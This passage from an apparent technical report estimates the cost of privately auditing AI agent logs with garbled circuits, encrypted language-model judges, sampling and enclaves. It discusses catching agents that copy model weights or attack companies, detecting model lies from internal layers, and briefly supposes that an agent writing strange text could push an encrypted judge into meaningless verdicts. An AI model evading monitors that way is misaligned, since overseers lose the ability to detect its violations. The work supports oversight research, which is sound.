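Adequate security would take more time and data traffic. With a 2,048-bit prime, each event would take roughly two minutes, so a million would take almost four years on one machine, or around $6,000 of rented time. Traffic would rise to nearly 8 TB. Nobody has built a version that uses elliptic curves, but it would probably reduce both time and traffic. Each label would be about 33 bytes long, which would cut traffic to about 1.3 TB. If computing each power took 0.1 milliseconds, a cautious assumption for a modern processor, the check would take about 66 days on one machine.

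Smaller circuits also help. Henzinger and colleagues note that even the hidden-specification protocol could use all the basic gate types, which would roughly halve the size of the circuits, as long as both sides know the number of gates of each type. The developer would then learn slightly more about the rule, since many XOR gates would suggest that the rule involves arithmetic.

If the rule is public, the audit can use a better garbling technique such as half gates, which sends two 16-byte rows for each AND gate and nothing for an XOR gate. Even if all 7,127 gates were AND gates, a million events would require about 0.23 TB of traffic.

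Batching can mean combining events or checking less often. With a counting rule, the developer can add up a period's events and submit the totals, as the door counter does with everyone who has passed since the last round. Checking once an hour instead of once a minute cuts the work by a factor of 60, but it misses violations that begin and end within the hour. Batching helps little with rules about order, because the circuit still has to process each event.

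With homomorphic encryption, batching puts several events into one ciphertext. Luo and colleagues used ciphertexts that hold 4,096 numbers, and an event's vector has 256, so up to 16 events might fit in each. This could shrink the queries for a million events from 331 GB to about 21 GB. SealCall doesn't batch events this way, and doing so would require a different way of adding up the scores.

### Checking a sample

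An auditor can save much more by checking only a random sample. Suppose a share p of the events break a rule, and the auditor checks n of them. The chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, the auditor needs:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If one event in 10,000 is a violation, the sample needs about 30,000 events, however long the log is. Checking them would take 6.6 days with the door-counter circuit, 35 minutes with secret sharing and 88 minutes with encrypted similarity. The formula assumes that the check detects every violation in the sample. If it detects only 70% of them, the sample needs about 43,000 events.

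Sampling works for finding frequent problems but not a single catastrophe. If one event in a log of a million breaks a rule, the auditor has to check 950,000 events for a 95% chance of finding it. The auditor therefore needs to check every event against rules that prohibit copying a model's weights or attacking another company, but can use a sample for a rule about routine approvals.

For rules with memory, an auditor has to sample whole sessions rather than single events, and check each session from the beginning. In the worked example, event 5 breaks the restricted-file rule only because of what happened at event 4. An auditor that drew event 5 alone would start with the memory at 0 and find no violation.

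The number of sessions an auditor needs to check depends on how the violations are distributed. Suppose a million events form 1,000 sessions of equal length, and 100 events are violations. If each violation is in a different session, checking about 29 sessions, or 29,000 events, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one agent committed all 100 violations in a single session, the auditor would have to check 950 sessions for the same chance. Sampling sessions doesn't work for rules that add up behaviour across sessions, such as a daily limit on payments.

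As with any random check, the auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has sealed the log.

### A language model that reads encrypted text

Rules that need judgement require the most computation. A language model can apply them, but running one on encrypted text takes far more computation than any of the circuits above.

The best published times are for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it processed 128 encrypted tokens, or roughly 100 words, in 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only "prefill", in which the model reads its input and prepares to produce the first token of its answer. An auditor needs little computation beyond prefill to get a yes-or-no verdict.

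If every event were 128 tokens long, a million events would take three years on one H100. Eight H100s working together on each event would take 293 days. If each GPU handled its own events instead, the eight would take only 137 days, because they would not have to exchange data. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 137-day run would cost about $79,000.

Real agent transcripts are much longer. A transcript of five million tokens would make about 39,000 pieces of 128 tokens and take 43 days on one H100. The model would process each piece separately, so it couldn't detect that a promise made in one piece was broken in another. Longer pieces would help but need more memory.

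Memory is already a constraint. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's weights have to be converted into a format that suits encrypted computing, even though they are not secret from the computer that runs the model. For Llama-3-8B, the converted weights take up 112 TB, compared with about 16 GB for the ordinary weights. The researchers used regularities in the format to compress them about a hundredfold. The computer also needs special keys from the owner of the data, typically 10 to 50 GB in total, which the owner has to send only once.

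Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Themis that fits the same model and input length on a single H100, with a peak of 58.9 GiB of GPU memory. It took 366.4 seconds, but its code is public, so both sides can inspect it.

Secure computation is an alternative, in which two or three parties run the model together on hidden data. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, collected results from 62 systems of both kinds. The table sets some of them beside the encrypted runs:

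| Method | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Time | Memory, storage or traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic, You and colleagues | 8 billion | One H100 | 94.5 s for 128 tokens | Not listed |
| Homomorphic, Fan and colleagues | 8 billion | One H100 | 366.4 s for 128 tokens | 58.9 GiB of GPU memory |
| Two parties and a dealer (SIGMA) | 7 to 13 billion | GPUs | 23 to 38 s per pass, without preparation | 12 to 19 GB of traffic, 255 to 419 GB of keys |
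| Three parties (PUMA) | 7 billion | Fast local network | 164 s for each further token | 2.1 GB of traffic |
| Two parties, mixed methods (BumbleBee) | 7 billion | Ordinary processors | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB of traffic |

SIGMA looks fastest only if we leave out the keys, which a dealer has to prepare for each query. A million queries to the smaller model would need 255 petabytes of keys. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a system of the same type, also counts keys separately for each run of the model. It tests the system with one GPU per party and reports the time to make the keys as well as the time to use them.

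Larger models would be even slower. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds without encryption, a slowdown of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The largest model in their survey that ran under full conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a result from 2024. An auditor who wanted a judge as capable as the agents it was checking would therefore have no tested way to run it under encryption.

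### Are these costs falling?

Running times are falling quickly for small models. In the original test of a system called THOR, BERT-Base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, took 602 seconds on one A100 GPU. You et al. ran THOR's method in 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined homomorphic encryption with secure computation and was 1.3 to 9.8 times faster than earlier combinations of the two.

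These ratios need careful interpretation. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems in their survey and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. The systems in every other pair differed in what they protected, which resources they counted or how closely they followed the original model. Every reported speed-up also involved some change besides a better protocol.

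When a result looks fast, batching is often the reason. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input for BERT on a GPU, averaged over 256 inputs, so the whole batch would take about ten hours. That would be too slow for a chatbot but fine for an audit of saved logs, where nobody is waiting for a particular answer.

Encrypted models may also be unreliable on unusual inputs, because the software replaces some of the model's functions with polynomials that are accurate only within a certain range. Fan and colleagues chose the ranges using ordinary text. They note that this doesn't guarantee every input will stay inside them, so they added safety margins and checks. An agent that wrote very strange text might still push a judge outside its range and get a meaningless verdict. This is an inference that they did not test, but an auditor should test it before relying on such a judge.

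### The same judge in an enclave

An enclave avoids nearly all of this extra work because the model inside it processes ordinary text. Schnabl and colleagues measured a cost of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary GPU. At that rate, a million events of 128 tokens each would cost about $154, or about $164 in an enclave that added 7%. Processing the same events in their own enclave, which had no GPU, would cost around $7,400 and take over two years on one machine.

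*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives 5% to 7% as the typical slowdown on NVIDIA's protected GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, but they also report much slower cases. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 GPUs. Protection made it 33% to 38% slower when the auditors' software also recorded the model's internal numbers.

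The difference comes from the connection between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, but the enclave has to encrypt everything that travels to and from it. Normally, a feature called CUDA Graphs records the hundreds of instructions needed to generate each token once, then replays them with a single command. The auditors' software can't read the internal numbers during a replay, so it turns this feature off. The processor then has to send each instruction separately, and the enclave slows each one down.

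| Set-up | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Replay off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Replay off, recording internal numbers | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1 itself, the first and last slowdowns were 6.7% and 33.4%. In the same table, turning off replay made the model 3.6 times slower even without protection, a far larger effect than the enclave's. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that better software could keep replay on for most of the model.

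A judge that only answers yes or no can keep replay on, so the lower figures of 5% to 7% should apply. METR's reviewers spent about $400,000 in credits on AI agents that read OpenAI's transcripts. If the same percentages applied to that work, running the agents in enclaves would have added $20,000 to $28,000.

Auditors may still want the audited model's internal numbers, because a lie may not be detectable from text alone. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and varied how much information the networks received. Access to one internal layer was crucial, while more data and computing helped only modestly. But data and computing mattered more than access for estimating unfairness between two groups. An auditor therefore can't always compensate for a log that lacks internal numbers by using more computing.

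For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, saving that layer with the log would take 82 GB for a run of five million tokens, compared with perhaps 20 MB for the text. Each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 KB. To save space, the developer could instead re-run its model on a few selected sessions, at the slower speeds in the table.

### Lawyers, reviewers and rule writers

For a simple formal rule, the human work will probably take much more time than the computing. The two sides have to agree on who may see what, who is liable for a leak and what happens if the audit flags something, and then review each other's software. Trask and colleagues reported that these two steps, not the computing, were the main bottleneck in the Gemini pilots.

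No published figure seems to exist for the staff cost of a private log check. Suppose two lawyers and four engineers spend three weeks on the first one. That is 90 person-days, or $135,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day. The garbled circuit for a million events would add about $1,000, or $6,000 at adequate security, so making the cryptography ten times faster would hardly change the total.

When a language model reads everything, computing can cost more than the reviewers' time. The three METR and Redwood reviewers spent six days each at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total. At the same assumed rate, their time would cost $27,000, excluding the time they spent writing the report, compared with $400,000 in computing credits.

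Writing the rules takes skill too. Henzinger and colleagues write theirs in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Karimi and colleagues say that programming their rules efficiently required knowing how the secret-sharing software handles numbers and converts between types of share. Few safety auditors have either skill, so an auditor who understands the harm will usually have to work with a programmer who can write the rule. They will also need realistic sample logs to test it, and an auditor with a secret rule can't simply ask the developer which samples would be useful.

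Running language models under encryption requires even more specialised staff. Jayashankar and colleagues note that the encrypted version of a model depends closely on details such as layer size and the number of tokens it processes. Replacing the judge with a better model can therefore mean redesigning much of the computation. New compilers automate a growing part of this redesign. Programmers previously had to plan by hand how to divide the work, but software by You and colleagues found a way to do so for Llama-3-8B on eight GPUs in about three minutes.

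Some of these costs are lower after the first audit. The parties can reuse most of a contract, and they don't have to review a protocol's software again if only the secret circuit has changed. Repeat audits with an enclave judge save less if the judge's plan contains the prompts, because both sides have to read and sign each new version of the plan. An auditor also has to keep paying people to replace hidden rules that developers have figured out.
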